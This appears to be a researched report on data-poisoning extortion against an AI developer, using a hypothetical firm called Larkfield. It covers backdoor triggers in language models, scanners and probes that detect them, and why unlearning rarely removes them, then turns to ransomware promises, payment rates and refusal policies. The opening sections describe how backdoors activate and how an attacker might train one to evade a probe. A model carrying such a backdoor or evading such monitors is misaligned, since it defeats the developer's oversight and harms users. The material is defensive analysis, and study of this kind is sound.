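Knowing the trigger helps a developer considerably. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a fixed sequence appeared in the prompt. Because the researchers knew the sequence, they could compare the models' internal activity with and without it. They identified features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and they could suppress the language switch by removing certain features. But the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch, so finding them didn't guarantee a repair.

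A developer may be able to start investigating a backdoor with only part of its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reported that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the original was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers. An attacker who reveals a fragment may therefore give away more than intended, but a developer that blocks only the exact trigger will leave variants that still work.

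Other backdoors respond only to more exact triggers. In tests by Souly and colleagues, models generally ignored similar but distinct triggers, so testing a model with approximate triggers doesn't prove that it is safe. If the trigger is something ordinary, such as a common file path, blocking it would also block customers' legitimate work. An attacker can therefore reveal such a trigger and still leave the developer with much of the loss.

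Developers can also search for backdoor triggers without any help from the attacker. Microsoft built a scanner that prompts a model to reproduce training text it has memorized and picks out phrases that stand out. It then tests whether each phrase dominates the model's attention and forces a nearly fixed answer, and ranks the likely triggers. The research behind it, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), found that similar methods can often recover whole poisoning examples, including the trigger.

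Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but most outsiders cannot. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) noted that on a task with more varied responses, writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models.

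Triggers based on a subject are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was further training of the model, or several short strings scattered through a conversation. There is no complete list of possible triggers to test, so a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

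A different approach is to catch the model as it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers, called linear probes, that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests, the probes separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, even when researchers built them without knowing the backdoor's trigger. But an attacker who knew about a probe might train the backdoor to evade it, and the result may not hold for other kinds of models.

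### Whether poison can be removed

A developer that has found every poisoned document can delete them and train again from scratch. Because this is expensive, researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to behave as though it had never seen certain data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on image classifiers and language models. Even with the complete set of poisoned examples, none could undo every type of attack. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. Even if Larkfield's sender provided a complete and accurate list of the poisoned documents, Larkfield might have to repeat the training.

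Attackers have little reason to hand over a full list of the data they poisoned. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer has found only some of the bad data. In most tests, the researchers altered 1% of an image classifier's training examples. Retraining without the identified examples failed even when they had identified 80% of the altered ones, because the rest taught the new model the same fault. One unlearning method removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, but it reduced the model's general accuracy and failed completely on a different attack that mixed up the labels of two categories. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

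These results probably make the developer's position in an extortion case look better than it is. Goel and colleagues assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the bad ones, but an extortionist chooses what to reveal and would presumably pick a document that looks nothing like the others.

Whether removing poisoned documents prevents a backdoor probably depends on how many remain. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor but 100 were not, so a developer that found 150 of the 250 might prevent it by retraining without them. If an attacker had planted 5,000, removing 90% would still leave 500, twice the number that worked.

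Further training on clean data is less demanding, since the developer doesn't have to find anything, but the evidence for it is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The file-path backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent hardly changed, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after three successive stages of clean training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) concluded that nobody yet knows how to remove backdoors effectively once a deployed model has learned them. Some methods have improved removal in the models researchers tested, but a developer shouldn't count on being able to remove a backdoor.

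### Measures that lower the loss

Backups are the main defence against attackers who destroy or encrypt data. They take storage and staff time, and the developer still loses any work done since the last copy. An intruder with an administrator's password may delete the backups first, so at least one copy should be offline or under separate credentials. A developer can't rely on its backups if nobody has recently restored a whole system from them, or if the last attempt took much longer than planned. Backups don't help when attackers flood a service with traffic; defending against that requires spare capacity and filtering.

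The cheapest way to limit the harm from a leak is to keep less data that an attacker could steal. A developer can delete old repositories, keep customer documents out of code storage and replace permanent passwords with credentials that soon expire. Engineers lose some convenience and project history, and the law may require the developer to keep certain records. It is a bad sign if a routine scan finds a working password in an old file, or if the developer can't say what a stolen repository contained.

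A developer can't delete the weights of a model it still sells, so it has to protect them from theft. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, rates that protection on a five-level scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers.

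Mehta added that existing safeguards may work against ordinary criminals, who make up most known extortionists. But the scale measures how well a company prevents the theft of weights, so a good rating wouldn't show that its training data or customer records were safe. According to Rosen, better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow model development.

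Contaminated packages require different checks. A digital signature shows that whoever held the signing key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the file is harmless. The infected TanStack packages had valid certificates. A developer can require a second person to approve each release from a separate device, and compare the published package with one built independently from the source code, though this slows down releases. If a public catalogue offers a version that doesn't match any build in the developer's records, something has gone wrong. A developer that knows which customers downloaded which version can limit the damage by warning them quickly.

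Developers can similarly protect training data by keeping a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the document. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend signing the original data, having whoever revises it sign the revision, and storing the history in a ledger that allows only additions. Developers should verify the database before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and investigate.

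These records show whether a document has changed since the developer collected it. A document that was already poisoned on the public web will pass every check, as will one added by a dishonest employee with permission to sign. Keeping every version takes up storage and slows data processing. The system is failing if documents turn up without an entry in the records, or if staff under deadline pressure train on data that didn't pass the checks.

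Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, argues that tracking all training data would give defenders a strong advantage, because they could filter out poisoned data before training or use the saved data in later audits. According to the note, leading AI companies probably can't yet reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for a different one. Fingerprinting the approved weights and checking the running model against them would help.

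Developers that save checkpoints can resume training from one instead of starting again. Souly and colleagues showed this in passing when they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point. They could reproduce the original procedure because Pythia's makers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states (running values that training uses to decide its next adjustment). A developer that saved only the weights couldn't resume so exactly. To tell whether a checkpoint is clean, a developer also needs to know which documents the model had already seen. It can test a checkpoint by resuming training from it and comparing the results with the original run.

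Each checkpoint is another copy of the weights that a thief could take, and stored training data can be stolen too. A developer could detect changed documents by storing only their fingerprints, but it couldn't retrain on those. The backups and checkpoints that protect against contamination can therefore make a leak worse unless the company guards them as carefully as the systems in use.

Model audits combine scans, behavioural tests and examination of a model's internal activity. They require computing power and specialist staff. Their main danger is false confidence. Forethought proposes experiments in which one team plants a backdoor and another tries to find it. A developer can test its own auditors this way, since auditors who miss a backdoor planted by colleagues may well miss one planted by an attacker. The developer should keep the details of the audit confidential, because an attacker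 who can practise against it will be harder to catch.

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the loss even if poisoned data goes undetected. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, since the agent must eventually issue the malicious command, whatever triggers it. A developer can run agents in isolated environments, give them only the permissions they need and require human confirmation for risky actions. These measures slow work and cause more interruptions, and the confirmation step offers no protection if people approve every request without reading it.

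### What a clean checkpoint is worth to Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield had just finished training its next model when the message arrived. Its estimated loss is $20 million: $8 million to repeat the training, $6 million for the delay, $2 million in lost business, and $4 million in customers' claims.

Larkfield has kept checkpoints and signed data records. Its access logs show that the intruder first reached the training data when the run was three-quarters complete, and the fingerprints of all the documents used earlier match the originals. Larkfield can return to the checkpoint from that point and repeat only the last quarter with verified data, which costs $2 million instead of $8 million. The cost of the delay falls from $6 million to $2 million. This is more than a quarter of the original because checking the records takes time.

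| | Without usable records | With a clean checkpoint and data records |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | $8 million | $2 million |
| Delay to the next model | $6 million | $2 million |
| Lost business | $2 million | $2 million |
| Claims from customers | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total loss, L | $20 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost of refusing | $6 million | $3 million |
| Expected cost of paying $2 million | $6 million | $4 million |
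| Most worth paying | $2 million | $1 million |

With p and q unchanged, refusing is now $1 million cheaper than paying. Returning to the checkpoint doesn't reduce lost business or customers' claims, because it can't stop the sender from publishing the code.

Larkfield might be wrong that the checkpoint is clean. If the intruder arrived earlier than Larkfield inferred from the logs, it would spend $4 million on the partial retraining and its delay, find the fault still there, and then lose the full $20 million. With an 80% chance that the checkpoint is clean, L averages 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $24 million, or $12.8 million. Paying is then worth at most $1.28 million to Larkfield, so it should still refuse the $2 million demand.

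Suppose the checkpoints and records cost $500,000 a year to maintain. If the checkpoint is clean, they cut the expected cost of a threat like this one from $6 million to $3 million, so they pay for themselves if Larkfield expects more than about one such threat every six years. This calculation leaves out their value after accidents and unannounced contamination.

The sender doesn't know about the checkpoint and may keep asking for $2 million. A demand for $800,000 would be harder to turn down, because paying it would cost Larkfield $2.8 million on average, slightly less than the $3 million expected cost of refusing.

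## Working out what a payment would buy

Larkfield's case for paying $800,000 depends on q, the chance of harm after a payment, being 0.2. So far, Larkfield has studied the sender's threat much more closely than the accompanying promise not to carry it out if paid. An extortionist needs the victim to believe both. Once paid, the sender already has the money, so Larkfield has to ask what reason the sender would still have to keep the promise.

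### How a promise can fail

Some attackers take the money and give nothing in return, and others come back for more. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that paid about €10,000 in 2021. The attacker then claimed that the price had been €10,000 per server and asked for roughly €1.3 million. The company had no backups, but it refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. An attacker can also sell stolen files privately, and the victim may never find out.

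Even an attacker who means to keep a promise may not control every copy of the files. Ransomware gangs often rely on affiliates, partners who carry out the break-in for a share of the ransom. In February 2024, an affiliate of the ALPHV gang attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid $22 million, as its chief executive confirmed to the US Senate. ALPHV then shut down, and the affiliate complained on a criminal forum that the gang had kept his share and that he still had the data. In April, a second group, RansomHub, demanded money from Change Healthcare and posted samples of the files.

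PowerSchool, which supplies software to schools, paid a ransom after an intruder stole student and teacher records in December 2024. It received assurances, including a video, that the intruder had deleted the data. In May 2025 the company acknowledged that somebody was using data from the same theft to extort several of its customers, so its payment had not protected those schools.

Police found similar evidence when they took over systems belonging to LockBit, another ransomware gang. SC Media reported in *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) that the operation showed criminals often keep victims' data after a payment. Keeping data is less harmful than publishing it, but anyone who later buys, steals or inherits the files can extort the victim again.

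Some harm has already happened by the time the demand arrives. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques (études)* quotes Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to extortion, as finding that paying to have stolen data deleted doesn't remove a victim's legal duty to report a breach or much reduce the risk of lawsuits. The developer bears costs like these whether or not it pays. If they come to H, refusing costs H + pL and paying costs R + H + qL, so H cancels out. A developer that includes H in L will overestimate what a payment is worth.

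### A key, a deletion and a disclosure

A victim can partly test a decryption key. In a negotiation that Meurs and colleagues reproduce, the Akira gang invited its victim to upload two or three encrypted files for a trial decryption. A successful trial shows that the gang has a working key for those files, but not that the key will open everything. Some victims in the study received keys that worked only on certain types of file, or that restored the files but left the computers unable to start. Victims at least learn of such failures quickly and can complain.

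Deletion is a much worse purchase because the victim cannot verify it. A video can show somebody deleting one copy, and a log is a text file that anyone can write. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's judgement that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". Strangers also email victims and offer to wipe the stolen files from the criminals' servers for $20,000 to $60,000. Security Arsenal, a security company, considers these offers almost certainly fake, since no evidence could prove that every copy had gone.

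A victim can judge how much a leak would hurt. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes two victims with backups whose attackers sent lists of the stolen files. One saw customers' data on the list and paid solely to prevent publication. The other decided that the files didn't matter and refused to pay, and the attacker published them.

Larkfield's sender offers to reveal which training documents are poisoned if Larkfield pays. This is harder to verify than a decryption key but easier than a promise to delete data. Larkfield could confirm that the list is partly true by examining each document and perhaps training a small model on it to see whether it does any damage. It still couldn't rule out an incomplete list, which a sender planning a second demand would have good reason to provide. Paying in instalments, with a batch of documents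 for each, would protect Larkfield from a sender who has nothing to reveal. It wouldn't protect against a sender who withholds the last batch, because Larkfield can't know which batch is the last.

There is no public record of a developer buying such a disclosure, so any estimate of q for this kind of disclosure is a guess. The sender also promises not to publish the code, which is an ordinary promise of deletion.

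### Models of the bargain

*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) adapts Selten's kidnapping game to encrypted data. In the model, an attacker who finds an offer too low ends the negotiation and leaves the data locked. If the victim refuses to pay, the data is certain to be lost, so p is 1. If the victim pays, the key works with probability β, so q is 1 − β. The payment rule therefore gives a limit of β times the value of the data.

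As in Selten's game, the victim's best offer is below that limit. Ryan and colleagues put it at

a/(1 + a) × β × value of the data

where a measures how readily the attacker walks away from a low offer. In the attacker's most profitable strategy, a is 4.68 and the key works about 82% of the time, so the victim pays at most 67.5% of what the data is worth. An attacker who spends less than half as much on making the key reliable can get only 55.4%. Reliability is therefore something attackers invest in because victims pay for it, although they stop short of perfection because it costs too much.

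The model assumes that the attacker always tries to return the data and that keys fail only through technical faults. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the attacker choose what to do after being paid. Restoring files takes some effort and deleting them takes almost none, so an attacker with no reputation to protect keeps the money and doesn't restore the files. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay, and the attacker destroys the data. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and it leaves both sides worse off than if the victim had paid and the attacker had restored the files.

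The result changes if future victims can learn how the attacker behaved. A paid attacker restores the files when the reputation gained by honesty plus the reputation lost by cheating is worth more than the effort of restoring them. The victim then pays if the ransom is below both the value of the data and the amount the victim can afford. The data's value falls during the negotiation because a decryption key can't recover business lost while the systems were down. Zhang and colleagues designed a protocol that lets the two sides settle on a price quickly without revealing their limits, but agreeing on a price doesn't make the attacker restore the files.

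A promise to delete files is also worthless if the attacker never took any. In the deception model of Meurs and colleagues, the attacker knows whether the theft succeeded, but the victim knows only the probability that it did. The attacker sets a ransom and decides whether to send evidence of a theft, such as a list of files, which costs more to produce if there was no theft. Depending on the costs, the game has five kinds of equilibrium. In some, only attackers who stole files send evidence, while in others attackers behave the same way whether or not they stole anything, so the victim can't tell which is the case.

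To see which was most likely in practice, the researchers drew on 452 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident-response company. Even with hindsight, they couldn't tell in about half of those cases whether the attacker had taken data. They concluded that attackers will usually claim a theft whether or not it happened, and that victims will pay. In that equilibrium the ransom is the cost of recovering without a key, plus the chance of a theft times the damage from a leak, minus the legal and other costs of paying. With their values it comes to

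20 + 0.6 × 10 − 10 = 16

A victim who was sure the data had been stolen would pay 20, and one who was sure it hadn't would pay 10. So the liar gains 6 from the victim's uncertainty, and the real thief loses 4.

Making false evidence more expensive to produce can increase the attacker's profit, because victims can then believe the evidence they see. In one of the paper's examples, raising that cost from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the attacker's average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. The model assumes that a payment gets back at least some files and reduces what the attacker publishes, so it covers lies about the theft but not broken promises. For Larkfield, the model is relevant to the 50% chance that the sender has what the message claims, which is a factor in both p and q.

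Good monitoring could narrow that uncertainty. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models a theft in which the attacker chooses a route out of the network and a copying speed, and the defender chooses how much unusual traffic triggers an alert. When both choose well, the attacker in the main example takes an average of about 1.1 of the 20 units of data. Storing more data makes the attacker copy for longer, but doesn't much increase the amount taken. Caulfield assumes that the first alert ends the theft, which is optimistic, and doesn't include a ransom in the model. Still, a developer with good traffic records might be able to show that a sender who claims to have everything could have taken only a little.

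### What a reputation guarantees

In one of the 2025 study's cases, a manufacturer paid about €22,000 and received one of the three keys it needed. It argued that failing to deliver the other two would damage the attacker's reputation, and received them without paying again.

Reputation works best at enforcing promises whose failure the victim can see. A key that doesn't work damages the gang's credibility straight away, while secretly keeping a copy of the files does it no harm until somebody uses the copy. Reputation therefore gives a gang a reason not to publish files a victim has paid for, but little reason to delete them, which fits what police found at LockBit. Reputation should lower q most for a decryption key and least for anything the victim can't check.

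A reputation also restrains an attacker only while it is worth more than the gain from cheating. ALPHV abandoned its name after the Change Healthcare payment, when $22 million was presumably worth more to it than staying in business under that name. The person threatening Larkfield might be able to sell the stolen code to a competitor for $500,000. An established gang would pass up that sale if being caught would cost it more than $500,000 in future ransoms. Someone who has sent one unsigned message has no reputation to lose, so they can take both payments and write to the next victim from a new address.

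GuidePoint Security, which negotiates with ransomware groups, concluded from its own cases and discussions with others in the industry that small, immature groups are much more likely to deceive victims, demand a second payment and supply tools that don't work. Well-known groups may also break their promises. In Krebs on Security (2026), Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B argued that Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, a gang whose members feud and betray one another, makes promises it has no intention of keeping. The article doesn't identify a victim that paid and was then betrayed, but a gang that can't control its own members can hardly guarantee what they will do with their copies of the stolen data.

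### What payers have received

The most detailed figures come from a 2025 study by Meurs and colleagues, based on police and incident-response records of 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a key, eight received one that was late or faulty, and at least nine faced a further demand. Even if no victim is counted twice, about five in six payers reported none of these problems. None of the further demands concerned stolen files that the attacker had failed to delete. The researchers concluded that attackers mostly honour their agreements.

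That is probably fair for keys in those years. The data is weaker evidence about deletion, because a victim would not have known to report an attacker who quietly kept a copy. The researchers also say that the figures for missing keys are probably too low, and the data ends before the Change Healthcare and PowerSchool payments.

Other figures look much worse. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* reports that only 10% of surveyed payers recovered more than 90% of their data, and 69% were attacked more than once. Veeam owns Coveware and sells backup software, so it has an interest in discouraging payment. More importantly, the 69% figure doesn't show that the same criminals returned, and Veeam gives no matching figure for companies that refused to pay. Data from the security company Proofpoint, reported by SC Media, is closer to a measure of broken promises. In Britain, 22% of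 the organisations that paid faced another extortion attempt, though it isn't clear how many of those attempts came from the attacker they had paid.

### How many victims pay

For 2025 and 2026, estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 15% to more than half, mainly because they are based on different groups of victims.

Incident-response firms report how many of their own clients pay. Coveware (2026) reported that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and to 15% where the attacker had only stolen data. It linked the fall to growing concern about what happens after a payment. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, gives GuidePoint's rate for the third quarter as under 21% and cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay.

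Chainalysis traces payments through cryptocurrency records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives Chainalysis's estimate for 2025 as 29%, down from 63% a year earlier, while LeMagIT and Trent put it at 28%. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations and counted only those whose data attackers had encrypted.

| Who counted | Which victims | Period | Share that paid |
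|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients, data theft only | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| GuidePoint, relayed by Trent | Its own negotiation cases | Third quarter of 2026 | Under 21% |
| Chainalysis, relayed by Infosecurity Magazine | Estimate from traced payments | 2025 | 29% |
| Verizon, relayed by Trent | Ransomware victims among the breaches it examined | 2026 report | 31% |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 2026 report | 48% |
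| Proofpoint, relayed by SC Media | Extorted organisations worldwide | 2026 report | 54% |

Incident-response firms see a selected sample of victims. Their clients can afford professional help, and the firms' advice presumably affects what those clients do. According to Veeam (2026), companies with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 75% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter and larger ones another 19%, which leaves very few of the smallest businesses. A company that pays quietly without calling anyone won't appear in these firms' figures. The median payment was $59,556 in Chainalysis's data for 2025 and $769,000 in the Sophos survey, so the two sources are not measuring the same population.

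The fall in payments for data theft seems to reflect what victims have learned about the promise. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% of victims paid in a 2021 campaign by the CL0P gang, which stole data without encrypting anything. At the time, many organisations saw payment as a way to make the problem go away. That figure covers one campaign, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2026 figure of 15%, but Coveware reports that such campaigns now earn less.

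These percentages measure how many victims thought a payment was worth making or felt they had no choice. They don't measure whether the attackers kept their word, so none of them is an estimate of q.

### Larkfield's second look at q

Larkfield got 0.2 by multiplying a 50% chance that the sender has what the message claims by a 40% chance that such a sender would use it after being paid. Its staff had considered only senders who publish the code anyway or sell it, and they now add partners and second demands. The table shows what they would expect if they paid 100 senders who had the material, counting each sender once. All the numbers are illustrative.

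| What happens after the payment | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The sender carries out the threat anyway | 25 | 25 |
| The sender sells the code | 15 | 15 |
| A partner leaks another copy | not considered | 10 |
| The sender demands more and acts when Larkfield refuses | not considered | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 56 |

The new q is 0.5 × 0.56, or 0.28. Larkfield leaves p at 0.3 because it already accounted for anything a partner might do after a refusal. With L at $20 million, the largest payment worth making falls from $2 million to (0.3 − 0.28) × $20 million, or $400,000. Paying the $2 million demand would now cost $7.6 million on average, against $6 million for refusing.

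The 0.08 increase in q removes four-fifths of the payment's value because p and q were close to begin with, and another 0.02 would remove the rest. If the clean checkpoint reduces L to $10 million, the limit is only $200,000. Paying the $800,000, which looked slightly better than refusing, would now cost $3.6 million on average, compared with $3 million for refusing.

Larkfield could try to bargain. Meurs and colleagues analysed transcripts of 237 ransomware negotiations. None of the negotiations with ten messages or fewer produced a discount, but 86% of those with more than 100 did, with a median discount of 66%. Larkfield would need 80% off the original $2 million, a price of $400,000, just to break even.

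## Setting a refusal policy that attackers believe

So far, Larkfield has treated the demand as the only one it will receive, but paying may attract more. A company can therefore save money overall with a refusal policy, even if paying would be cheaper for each individual demand. Such a policy is a rule, set before any demand arrives, that the company won't comply with extortion.

To show this, we need a case in which paying costs less than refusing. Larkfield's earlier estimates provide one if the sender asks for $1 million. With L at $20 million, p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, refusing still costs $6 million on average, while paying costs $5 million ($1 million plus 0.2 × $20 million). With q at the revised 0.28, paying would cost $6.6 million, more than refusing, so there would be no dilemma.

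Now suppose that a company known to pay faces three such attempts a year, while a company known to refuse faces two. The paying company loses $15 million (3 × $5 million), and the refusing company loses $12 million (2 × $6 million). The refusing company loses $1 million more on each demand but $3 million less over the year. These numbers are illustrative, and Larkfield knows least about the number of attempts.

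Refusal wins if the paying company's attempts, divided by the refusing company's, exceed

pL/(R + qL)

which is 6/5, or 1.2. In other words, paying has to attract at least 20% more attempts before refusal becomes the better policy. The break-even ratio depends on the size of the demand.

| Demand | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $6 million | $6 million | 1.0 |
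| $1 million | $5 million | $6 million | 1.2 |
| $500,000 | $4.5 million | $6 million | 1.33 |
| $200,000 | $4.2 million | $6 million | 1.43 |

A policy of refusing is harder to justify when demands are small, because each payment saves more. But the ratio can't rise above p/q, which is 1.5 here, even if the attacker asks for almost nothing. With three attempts against two, refusing is therefore better whatever the size of the demand.

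This only works if attackers know about the policy and choose their targets accordingly. If they don't, Larkfield faces two attempts a year either way, and refusing costs it $2 million a year more than paying. The worm that reached Mistral spread through a package that anyone could install, so a refusal policy would not have kept it away, though it might have affected what the thieves did with the files. Attackers might also punish a known refuser to frighten others. If that raised p from 0.3 to 0.375, the two refusals would cost $15 million and refusing would no longer save money.

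### Evidence from kidnapping

No public study appears to have measured this ratio for software companies. The nearest evidence comes from political kidnapping, where some governments refuse concessions and others reportedly pay.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates how much kidnappers' past successes in negotiation increased later kidnappings. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany and Italy. Its model treats kidnappings as random events and estimates when their underlying rate changed. Depending on the group, successful negotiations encouraged an estimated 64% to 87% more kidnappings for 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more for 1978 to 2013.

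An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), similarly found that past concessions led to more later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

Even the lowest estimate, 26%, is above the 20% that Larkfield needs. But it measures the effect of past concessions on later kidnappings, which isn't quite the same as comparing a company that always pays with one that never does. The concession rates that Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* show that the countries differed less than those two companies would.

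| Nationality of hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly concede | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap because most of the ten countries belong to the EU. The American figures may also include concessions that other governments made to free Americans.

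Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the Rand Corporation in 1972, found little historical evidence that the American refusal policy reduces kidnappings. He used a University of Maryland database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year. Americans were the most frequent victims of terrorist kidnappers, followed by Britons with 149 cases, the French with 143 and Germans with 108. The two governments with the clearest refusal policies had the most citizens taken. This may be because Americans and Britons are more numerous abroad, or more hated, so it doesn't show that refusal fails. Brandt and colleagues instead asked how many more kidnappings there would have been if those governments had conceded.

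Their answer depends on separating the effect of concessions from other causes of kidnapping. Kidnappings rise where there is war and fall where police catch the kidnappers. After 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. That would have raised the number of victims from paying countries even if nobody had paid. Many kidnappers also seize whoever is available, and some criminal gangs then sell the hostages to terrorists. Of the 356 American cases, 118 had unknown perpetrators. Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from a government or a family.

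He also describes two studies that disagree with Brandt and colleagues. Loertscher and Milton, writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2015, found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality, and no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens. New America, a think tank, studied the cases of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

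Both studies found that refusal made things worse for the hostages. Jihadist captors killed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of their other Western hostages. Their hostility to the United States probably explains part of the gap. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* adds that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its data came after 2010, when France resolved to pay less and attempt more rescues. But five of the 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so fewer payments can't account for all the deaths. These findings give Larkfield reason to take seriously the possibility that a refusal policy raises p.

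Jenkins's cases suggest that paying attracts attackers more reliably than refusing deters them. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to make concessions, and kidnappings continued there too. In Argentina the government refused, so guerrillas turned to companies. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the often brutal suppression of the guerrilla groups.

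On this evidence, a refusal policy could still be worthwhile for Larkfield. The ratio can exceed 1.2 because paying attracts extra attempts, even if refusing doesn't deter anyone.

### Why a policy is hard to keep

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. But the government may later want to break that pledge. As *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) explains, the government doesn't know who the hostages will be when it makes the pledge. If kidnappers capture someone important enough, refusing may do the government more harm than giving in. Economists call a plan time inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when it must be carried out.

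Larkfield has this problem even with an ordinary demand. Even if its policy was sensible in January, paying a $1 million demand in June would still leave it $1 million better off than refusing. An attacker who works this out will expect a payment and make the demand despite the policy. A larger L makes paying more tempting. If L turned out to be $60 million, meeting the $1 million demand would cost Larkfield $13 million on average, including the payment, and refusing would cost $18 million, so breaking the policy would save $5 million.

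The prospect of future demands gives Larkfield some reason to keep its word. If other attackers hear that it has paid and start treating it as a company that pays, its losses rise by $3 million a year. Over a one-year horizon, paying is tempting only if the chance of this is below one in three. But managers can easily persuade themselves that a payment will stay secret, even though the attacker who received it can tell others. A chief executive who expects to leave soon may not care about next year's demands.

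### Ways to bind the company

A penalty for paying will hold Larkfield to its policy only if it exceeds what Larkfield would save by paying, which is (p − q)L − R. That saving is $1 million for the present demand, and it can't exceed $2 million while L stays at $20 million.

The easiest way to set up a penalty for giving in is to state the refusal policy publicly. The statement costs little unless the company breaks it, and then customers and the press may hold the lapse against the company. Avoiding that embarrassment may be worth less than $1 million to Larkfield. Attackers can test the statement by sending a small demand or by finding out what the company did the last time it was threatened.

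The American government's experience shows how a public pledge loses force. In 1973 the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Sudan. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the group killed both men hours later. The refusal became general policy, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. American families and employers could also pay ransoms without government interference. Jenkins points out that outsiders may see these distinctions as inconsistencies. A developer that promises not to pay but lets its insurer or a consultant pay on its behalf will weaken its pledge in the same way.

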